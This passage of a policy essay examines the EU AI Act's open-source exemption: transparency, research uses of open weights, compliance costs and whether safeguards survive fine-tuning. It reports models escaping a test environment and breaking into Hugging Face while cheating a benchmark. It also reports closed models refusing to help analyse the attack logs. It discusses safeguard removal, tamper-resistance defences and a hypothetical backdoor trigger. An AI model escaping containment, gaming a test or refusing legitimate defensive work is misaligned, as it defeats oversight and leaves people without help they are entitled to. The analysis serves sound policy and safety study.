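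The scores measure how much companies disclose when no law forces them to, and companies that qualify for the exemption are in much the same position. The scores are not evidence that anyone broke the law. The researchers chose the models in May 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Companies give the technical documentation to authorities on request, so they can keep good records without publishing them. Meta's licence would also disqualify Llama 4, the model on which the index scored Meta, from the exemption.

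Evidence from smaller developers is weaker. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched Hugging Face's public pages for references to the Act (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). Of the more than 4.2 million repository cards they collected (the description pages for models, datasets and apps), only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Two of the researchers classified each match by hand. Of the 1,012 cards that described models, 94% contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or a paragraph, and many of these statements did not explain how the developer had complied.

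This tiny share is less alarming than it looks, because many of the uploads are small experiments or modified copies whose makers probably have no obligations under the Act, and a developer can document a model thoroughly without mentioning any law.

The earlier research that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite is more useful because it examines the documentation itself. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, and that developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. The share of models with a card has since risen to 66%, but the newer count includes any card file, even one with no meaningful content. Mamirov and colleagues compared 100 model cards with the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems and found that the cards usually included the technical details but lacked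 most of the safety information. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 38% of models had a licence declared in a form that software can read.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers don't mention the Act because they think the open-source exemption covers them, and warn that many may be mistaken. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model with no licence, or with an empty model card, must still provide the full documentation.

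Before the Act took effect, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, assessed 45 text and image generators on 14 dimensions of openness, from training data to technical documentation. They found that the developers of many systems marketed as open source released the weights at best and withheld information about the training data.

In December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of that work, similarly called Mistral's third generation of models "lightweight on openness". One of them, Ministral 3 8B, probably qualifies for the exemption.

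### Deciding who is exempt when records are missing

The exemption is partly circular. A provider qualifies only if its model is not a systemic-risk model, which depends largely on the model's training compute and capabilities. But an exempt provider doesn't have to document training compute or evaluation results, so a provider could decide that it is exempt and keep no record of the facts that would show whether it was right.

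The Commission's own guidelines suggest that these records matter. The Commission strongly advises providers who argue that a model over the threshold is not a systemic-risk model to supply the number of training examples, their data curation methods, and their training techniques. Annex XI lists much the same information, but an exempt provider doesn't have to record any of it.

The duty to notify the Commission closes part of the gap, and it applies even to models with an open licence. A provider must report a model within two weeks of learning that its training compute has exceeded or will exceed 10^25 FLOP. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, write down their method and assumptions, and keep monitoring compute if the estimate is below the threshold. This would restore one of the most important missing records,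 but the guidelines are not binding, and a provider that stays below the threshold doesn't have to send its estimate to anyone.

Estimates close to the threshold are also uncertain. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, but the true total could be as high as 8 × 10^24 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

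Outsiders would struggle to catch the error because the legal total includes computation that leaves no visible trace in the weights. A developer that uses a model to write private training data must count the computation for all the text the model generates, including text the developer later discards. The rough estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 leaves this computation out. If data generation and later stages of training took another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would reach the threshold, and nobody outside Moonshot could tell from the files.

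The Commission evidently expects some of these figures to be unavailable. Its guidelines include a fallback rule for people who modify a model and can neither find out nor estimate how much compute went into the original.

The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can fine a provider that fails to notify it or to comply with a request for information. These powers work better when a company has records it would rather not share than when it never made any. If the Commission asks in 2029 about a training run from 2026, the engineers may have left and the logs may be gone. The company can reconstruct an estimate, but the Commission will have little to check it against.

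Capabilities are easier to establish because the Commission can download an open model and test it without asking the provider for anything. If the model performs as well as the most advanced systems, the Commission can classify it as a systemic-risk model, however much compute was used to train it. The circular problem is therefore fairly mild for capabilities, though it is serious for compute and data.

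### What direct testing can replace

This ability to test is also the best reply to the whole objection. A document about a closed model is the developer's account, and readers often have no good way to check it. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM, both open developers, released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model trained on the questions can score high without being very capable.

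With the weights, outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's description of the model. They can write new questions, run them on a fixed copy of the model, and repeat the test a year later. They can also examine the calculations inside the model and test how it behaves with its safeguards removed. Outsiders can test a closed model over the internet too, but its developer can see what they are doing, change the model between tests, or close their account. Outsiders can often learn more about what a model can do from its weights than from the documents that the exemption waives.

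Direct testing therefore serves some regulatory purposes well. An authority can use it to measure dangerous capabilities, look for bias and investigate complaints about a model's behaviour. A downstream firm can check whether the model is good enough for its product. Both need skilled staff and suitable hardware, and a small authority may not be able to run a model with a trillion weights. They also usually have to wait until release, when other people have the weights too.

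Testing a model does not help a regulator who needs to know about the past. It cannot show whether the developer respected copyright, which is why lawmakers kept the copyright duties. It also cannot show how much energy was used in training. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites an estimate that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and a forecast that their demand will double by 2030. A government that wants to know how much of this goes into training models has to get the figures from developers. An investigator who wants to know whether a company ignored a warning from its own safety team also has to get that information from the company.

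Tests can also miss things that training records would reveal. Suppose someone has slipped in training examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular phrase. The model will pass every test that leaves out the phrase, and outsiders are unlikely to guess it. With a record of where the data came from, they would at least know which sources to check.

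## Testing the research and innovation argument

The research and innovation argument has to justify the parts of the EU exemption that transparency cannot, such as freeing foreign providers from appointing a representative. It has three steps:

1. Open models let people without large budgets study AI, adapt it and compete with the leading companies. Many others benefit without paying, so open models are a public good.
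2. Legal duties cost time and money, which unpaid developers lack.
3. If the law imposed those duties, developers would publish fewer open models and the public would lose some of the benefit.

There is good evidence for the first step, that open models are useful. But judging an exemption also requires knowing how many of these models depend on it.

### Research that needs the weights

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o is closed, but OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service, so the researchers could run this experiment without the weights.

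To find out what had changed inside a model, other researchers needed an open one. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on bad advice. They recorded the numbers the model computed while answering and found a consistent difference in those numbers between harmful and harmless answers. When they removed this difference from versions of the model trained on other kinds of bad advice, much of the harmful behaviour disappeared. Outsiders could not do this with GPT-4o because its internal calculations stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's researchers published a comparable analysis of GPT-4o later that year.

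Researchers need more than a model's weights to replicate its training. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data or full training code, so Hugging Face started Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts. The team had R1 write solutions to about 220,000 maths problems and published the solutions as training data. The result approximates DeepSeek's method, but researchers cannot use it to confirm what DeepSeek did.

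Fully open models make this work much easier. Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit, publishes its training data and copies of its models saved at several points during training, so researchers can trace when an ability appears. But Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The EU exemption does nothing to reverse this decline.

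### Adoption, prices and languages

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because automated software may fetch the same file thousands of times and a company can download a model once and serve a million customers. The number of derivative models is better evidence that people are adapting what they download. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models alone.

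Open models are also cheap to use. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Nagle and Yue tracked daily use of OpenRouter, a site that offers many companies' models through one interface, from May to September 2025. Closed models handled close to 80% of the text and took nearly 96% of the revenue, and the researchers estimated that users were missing out on savings of 70%. By June 2026, all five of the models that processed the most text on the site were open, according to Business Standard (2026). But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running AI models, and it attracts people willing to switch.

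Competition from open models may also lower prices for people who never use one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source AI, reports that costs have fallen by up to 50 times in three years. According to the underlying figures in Business Standard, the cost of performance similar to GPT-4's has fallen from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open releases by Meta and DeepSeek in 2024, which forced competitors to respond. Better chips and more efficient software would have reduced prices anyway, so the open models' share of the saving is uncertain.

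The evidence on local languages is weaker. Open weights let a university in Tallinn improve a model's Estonian without asking permission, and Hugging Face reports that people mostly use models developed in their own region, often because those models handle their language better. Three South Korean models were trending on the site at once in February 2026, after the government had begun funding national developers. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that among models on the site that list any language, over 75% list English and only 4.4% list Chinese, the next most common.

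### Who publishes the most-used models

Companies train nearly all the popular open language models, though supporters of the exemption often have volunteers and universities in mind. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. Of these 70 models, 67 come from companies, mainly Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. The other three come from EleutherAI, the research group mentioned earlier, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026. Ai2's models had 14.8 million, counted from August 2025.

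Hugging Face's download figures seem to contradict this. It reports that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from around 70% to 37%. These figures cover every kind of model, with each download credited to whoever uploaded the file. Many independent uploaders compress or adapt a company's model so that it runs on ordinary computers. This work is useful and is much of what supporters of the innovation argument promise, but it depends on a company having trained the original.

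Light modification does not legally make someone a provider, so even without the exemption, most volunteers would not have the duties it removes.

### What the lifted duties would cost

The duties apply to models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 70,000 hours to reach that threshold, which would cost about $140,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Hobbyists rarely take on projects of this size, though a developer may have a grant or donated computing time.

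Good figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise to meet the Act's requirements, but they don't estimate the cost. If the documentation took one researcher 20 working days at €500 a day, it would cost €10,000, which is noticeable next to a small project's computing bill but trivial for Alibaba. A team that kept poor records could spend several times more, and a foreign developer would also have to pay a representative.

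| Developer | Owes the lifted duties without an exemption? | What the exemption saves |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who compresses or lightly fine-tunes a model | Usually not | Nothing |
| University or non-profit that trains its own general-purpose model | Probably, once it publishes | Weeks of staff time, plus a representative if it is outside the EU |
| Large company with a model below the systemic-risk level | Yes | A tiny part of the budget |
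| Company with a systemic-risk model | Yes | Nothing, because it cannot qualify |

The exemption therefore helps most in the second row, which has few popular models. Developers in that row still have to produce the copyright policy and the training summary, which may take as much work as the documentation they can skip.

### Whether companies would release the models anyway

Large companies have commercial reasons to publish weights, and a few weeks of paperwork would hardly weaken them. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to business customers in South-East Asia, Africa and elsewhere. Developers who build on Qwen create more versions of it, which attract more users and potential cloud customers.

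Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more direct test. It has 104 billion active weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). By the same rough estimate as for Kimi K2.5, its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly half as many as Moonshot used for that smaller model. K3 is therefore probably too large to qualify for the exemption, but Moonshot still published the weights. Meta likewise released Llama 4 under a licence that doesn't qualify.

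The exemption may have more influence on the choice of licence. Mistral moved its small models from a research-only licence to Apache 2.0 after the Act's duties began to apply. The exemption gave it a reason to switch, but so did Chinese competitors, who were giving away similar models on permissive terms.

Smaller developers might react differently. A non-profit outside Europe that had to pay a representative could keep publishing its models and exclude EU users. In that case, the duties would reduce Europeans' access more than the world's supply of open models.

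### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study when an exemption would persuade a company to open its model. In the game, a "generalist" owns a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" can fine-tune it for a particular field.

Before they play, a regulator announces a threshold θ between 0 and 1, which is how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption. The penalty p is what the generalist must spend on legal compliance if its model falls short. In other words, p is what the exemption is worth. The game then has three stages:

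1. The players agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist's share is δ.
2. The generalist chooses an openness level ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions).
3. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it, from initial performance α₀ to final performance α₁.

Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but leaves it to pay for running the model. The generalist saves on running costs and gains some reputation, but gives up licence and subscription income. Its payoff is

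(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where ε measures the reputational benefit, c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance, and p drops out if ω is at least θ. Revenue equals final performance. The generalist is indifferent between staying almost fully closed and opening just enough to qualify when

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

The generalist keeps the model closed and pays p if p is below this value, and opens the model to exactly θ if p is above it. A stricter threshold or a better model therefore requires a larger penalty to get the generalist to open the model. For example, if δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.01 and the specialist adds nothing (α₁ = α₀), the formula becomes p = 1.39 × θ × α₀. At a threshold of 0.5, compliance would have to cost about 70% of the model's revenue before the generalist gained by opening it.

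That percentage depends on invented numbers and on the assumed cost of opening a model, so it is not a reliable estimate for any real company. The broader conclusion, that waiving a small cost will not persuade a company to give up a profitable closed model, is more believable.

Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome:

- When the initial model is weak, a suitable threshold and penalty can make both players better off. The generalist opens its model partway, and the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share.
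- When the model is strong, regulation can still push the generalist to open it, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.
- When the threshold is too high for the penalty, the generalist stays closed and pays, so both players lose and nobody gets a more open model. If both are extreme, it withdraws the model altogether.

The game predicts that, without regulation, companies will open their weaker models and keep their best ones closed. Google does roughly this, but Moonshot gives its best model away, perhaps because a company that trails the leaders can win users from them by doing so. The game has only one generalist, so it cannot represent that kind of competition. It also leaves out safety risks and reduces openness to a single number, whereas the EU exemption depends on several conditions.

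The results also show a trade-off in the argument for the exemption. The lifted duties are mostly paperwork, so p is small for a large company. Raising p would make the exemption a stronger incentive, but it would also increase the burden on any small developer who narrowly failed to qualify.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the innovation argument is an open letter dated 24 July 2026 that Microsoft hosts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter began with 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, though Anthropic had not.

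The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They add that competition spreads the gains from AI, that customers avoid depending on one supplier, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared training resources, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights.

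The letter from Microsoft and its co-signers offers little evidence for the size of these benefits. As EconoTimes points out, it argues for open weights but reports no realised savings. It is also aimed mainly at restrictions on publishing weights rather than at the EU duties. A ban on publishing weights would end the research described above, but a duty to write technical documentation would not. The letter is therefore a much stronger argument for keeping open models legal than for exempting them from paperwork.

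Many signers would profit from wider use of open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells the chips that run every kind of model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Uber, DoorDash and many smaller signers buy AI services or build on them, so they gain from lower prices. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so its absence also fits its interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a safety reason instead, the loss of control over a model after release. OpenAI's and Google's positions are harder to explain this way because they mostly sell closed models, though both also publish some open ones. The list includes EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation but no universities, whose research the argument is supposed to protect.

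### Vetted access and its gatekeepers

Even if researchers need a model's weights, everyone else may not. A developer could lend the weights to vetted researchers under contract, run a service that shows them the model's internal calculations, or publish the weights after a period of testing. Soligo and colleagues could have done their experiments under any of these arrangements.

The usual reply is that somebody then has to decide who counts as a researcher. If the developer decides, it can reject critics or insist on approving their papers. A public body would have less reason to protect the developer, but it would probably favour established institutions over a student with an unusual idea. A developer or government can also withdraw hosted access at short notice, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

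Gatekeeping can block even users with an obviously legitimate purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports that closed commercial models refused, on security grounds, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so the company used open models on its own machines. This is one incident, and it involved refusals by models rather than a vetting programme. A good programme might have approved Hugging Face in advance, but only if someone had foreseen the need.

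The reply is a convincing argument for eventually publishing weights, but a weaker one for skipping tests beforehand. A 30-day government review, like the one in the American framework, would delay public research by a month, after which researchers would have the same freedom as before. For the most capable models, that delay seems small compared with the benefit of finding a serious danger while the developer can still withhold the weights.

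### The Act's separate research exemptions

The AI Act also has research exemptions that are separate from its open-source rules. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A university laboratory can rely on these exemptions while it trains a model and experiments on it internally.

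A laboratory may lose the research exemption when it publishes a model. Wernick and Meding point out that Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and the Commission treats an upload to a public repository as placing it on the market. Yet major AI conferences encourage researchers to publish code and models with their papers so that others can check the results.

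There are two good counterarguments. First, EU product law applies only to commercial activity, and a university that gives away a model may not be engaged in one. Wernick and Meding expect a broader reading of "commercial", because the Act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public bodies. The second counterargument, Recital 109, is more helpful to universities, since it excuses people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research from the providers' duties. But recitals are not binding, and this one leaves unclear whether researchers are still excused once they publish a model. Wernick and Meding admit that authorities are unlikely to make research organisations a priority. They worry more that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing at all.

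Releasing a model for research use only could support a researcher's claim of a scientific purpose, but the model would lose the open-source exemption. A university that trains a general-purpose model is probably safer publishing it under Apache 2.0 with the required information and preparing a copyright policy and training summary in case the research exemption does not apply.

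## Checking whether safeguards survive release

The third reason for exempting open models, that nobody controls a model after release, also affects safety testing. Suppose a law exempted every open model that refused nearly all harmful requests in an official test. The testers would examine the copy the developer planned to upload, but people could download the weights and change them, and some changed copies would no longer refuse. The regulator would have granted the exemption because of safeguards that users could remove.

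Developers tend to publish safety results for the model as supplied. The American company Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures would help a school choose a homework assistant, because pupils would use the model unmodified. They are much less useful for predicting what a criminal could do with Beam, since a criminal has good reason to modify it first.

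### Why open models lose their safeguards

Users who run a model themselves can leave out the filters around it. This matters because a closed model's filters can hide how rarely the model itself refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test the closed model three weeks before its release. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse, while versions with all their safeguards on refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

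If OpenAI had published the weights of the early version, users would have had a model that rarely refused such requests, even though the complete product had passed the test.

Trained refusals remain in a model's weights after release, but they are shallow. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it reads trillions of words. Developers teach it to refuse later, with far fewer examples. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, and safety examples made up 1.6% of the dataset for one of the later stages. This later training changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as putting a "wrapper" around a model's abilities. A little more training can change when the model refuses.

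*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and enough data. To judge how durable a safeguard is, a regulator therefore has to ask how much money, data and skill it would take to remove it.

### Results from modified models

Early evidence suggested that weakening a model's safeguards cost very little. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. They needed only ten training examples and less than $0.20, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. They got similar results with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Both models are old, and developers have had three years to improve their safeguards.

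Newer open models have not done much better. In *TamperBench*, one of the broadest comparisons so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open models of up to about eight billion weights. They used nine methods on each model, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. They tried many settings for each method and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a specific and convincing answer.

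Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Among the models with seven or eight billion weights and no special defences, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

The limit on lost knowledge makes these results more convincing. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to every harmful request and still be useless to a criminal. Some models had few safeguards to lose. Mistral's 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 at worst afterwards, so most of the problem was present at release.

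A high score means the model answers, but the answer may add little to what a criminal could find elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 14 language models on long tasks that imitated real fraud and cybercrime. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), AISI found that the models gave little practical help with fraud. AISI still rated "uncensored" open models, which answer requests that others refuse, as riskier than closed models with safeguards.

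Lost safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In July 2026, American and British government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a study of Moonshot's open model. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

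Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June. The July and December scores come from different tests, so they don't measure how much Moonshot improved. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Still, anyone can now download a model with cyberattack abilities comparable to those of the best closed models in June, and no developer can enforce safeguards on the copies.

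AISI treats the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses. In July it estimated the delay at four to seven months for cyberattack abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator that assumes an open model's refusals will last may waste that time.

### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. The Llama 3 model with eight billion weights scored an average of 0.35 after such training, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. Accidental damage was smaller but is likely to affect more organisations, because most people fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

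O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text. Some of the models had received extra training, after pretraining, to suppress dangerous biological knowledge. That defence soon stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with biological threats.

A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its discharge letters would probably check whether the new letters were accurate and well written, but it might not check whether the model still refused to advise a patient on a dangerous overdose. The model's page could still list the original developer's refusal rate, even though nobody had measured the rate for the hospital's version. Running the same refusal test before and after fine-tuning would catch much of any decline, and developers could help by publishing the test with the model. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the developer or the hospital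 must run it.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build defences into the weights. Some train a model against simulated tampering, so that later tampering has less effect. Others disrupt the internal calculations a model uses for dangerous subjects. These methods suit open models because the defence is part of the file people download.

Defences against hostile fine-tuning have a poor record. Casper and colleagues compared inventors' claims about their defences with the results of independent tests. Inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights, but independent testers have usually defeated the best defences within several hundred steps.

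The TamperBench results support the same conclusion. Five of its 21 models were versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 to which other researchers had already added defenses. The table shows results for two of these versions and for the original model.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst score after tampering (lower is safer) | Score on general test before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No special defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
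| Defended with CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| Defended with TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

CRL preserved the model's general ability but gave almost no protection against deliberate tampering. It did help prevent accidental weakening of the safeguards, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR gave a little protection but reduced general ability so much that few developers would release the resulting model. Part of its lower score on the general test came from not following the required answer format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

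Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood all the tampering while leaving the model useful. They also tuned two of the defences to resist a much weaker form of tampering, then tested them against it. In that test, one defence, Booster, cut the harmful score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, every version they tried still scored at least 0.82. A developer who reported only the weaker test could honestly present Booster as a success, so a regulator needs to know how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

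These defences might improve. Casper and colleagues suggest running them for longer, starting them during pretraining, or training against more kinds of tampering. For now, a developer's statement that a model is "tamper-resistant" is a poor basis for an exemption.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A more promising defence is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They filtered the data with a list of suspicious keywords and, in one version, also used a small classifier to review some of the flagged text. The keyword filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

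The filtered models knew much less than the others about dangerous biology and did about as well on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia did not fill the gaps. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after pretraining.

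That is the best result so far for a language model of this size, but the 10,000-step attempts took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. This would cost about $70 at the rental price of $2 an hour per chip assumed in the previous section. The experiment shows that the filtered models could withstand an attacker with $70 and the right data, but not what an attacker with $10,000 could do. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the difficulty of collecting the data would stop many people.

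Two later studies tried filtering on other subjects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by AISI, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and, in some models, also regularly adjusted the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at medicine, which they call suppression. Both studies then measured how easily more training restored what was missing.

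| Study | Largest model | Material removed | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Text on biological threats | Still resistant after about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | Lost performance restored for about $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion weights | Medical text | Restored after 0.10 million tokens |
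| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion weights | Medical text | Restored after 2.09 million tokens |

The results look contradictory, partly because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about dangerous biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted the next word in medical papers. A model can probably improve at that by picking up vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. A regulator therefore shouldn't rank the methods by the number of tokens.

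With suppression, recovery took 20 times as much compute as with filtering alone in the largest model, compared with three times as much in the smallest. If that trend continues, suppression could become a serious defence for large models. At present, recovery still takes very little compute. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, or roughly half a minute on the data-centre chip from the previous section. Finding good settings would take more compute than that, but the total would still be small.

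AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited data filtering as a justification for publishing weights. A regulator should ask such a developer for more than the fact that it filtered.

- **Filters miss things.** When researchers at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33%, measured from the level of random guessing. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report no loss of useful abilities, but two-thirds of the model's lead over guessing remained. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents, which loses less harmless text. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest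 model, this roughly doubled the training needed for recovery.

- **A gap in the data may not leave a gap in the model.** The data company Scale and its partners studied biological models whose developers had filtered out dangerous pathogens, and found that harmful knowledge could persist inside them and be recoverable.

- **The model can read.** O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models scientific abstracts that contained the answers to questions about biological threats. The models then answered well. A defence added after pretraining could prevent this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. A person who already has the right paper may not need the model's help, though an AI agent that finds and combines many papers could add more.

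- **Filtering suits some dangers better than others.** Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole areas of science or engineering. It gives little lasting protection against toxic language, which a model can easily learn again. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Filtering can also reduce the benefits that justify an exemption. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, removing medical text made the models worse at biology questions as well, while their general knowledge hardly changed. Filtering out virology might make an open model safer but less useful to vaccine laboratories.

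Beam's pretraining filters removed pornographic material and personal data. Reflection plans to add filters for particular kinds of harm to later models.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its family of open models. It trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and cybersecurity tasks that could cause harm, then compared them with other open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

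The modified versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. They were slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI judged that they did not substantially advance the frontier. The company published the weights partly because of these results.

This was a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate. OpenAI examined the model that a capable and hostile user might have, and compared it with what such a user could already download. That comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools. OpenAI also tested at the right time, because it could still keep the weights private.

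OpenAI judged its own model, however, and had a commercial interest in the result. The test covered two fields and the training methods of 2025. People will still have copies of gpt-oss when better methods arrive, and Casper and colleagues warn that simple changes can make a model much more capable than advertised. A regulator could reduce these problems by having outsiders repeat the tests and requiring a safety margin. Comparing each release only with earlier ones also lets the accepted level of danger gradually rise, which matters for deciding where an exemption should end.

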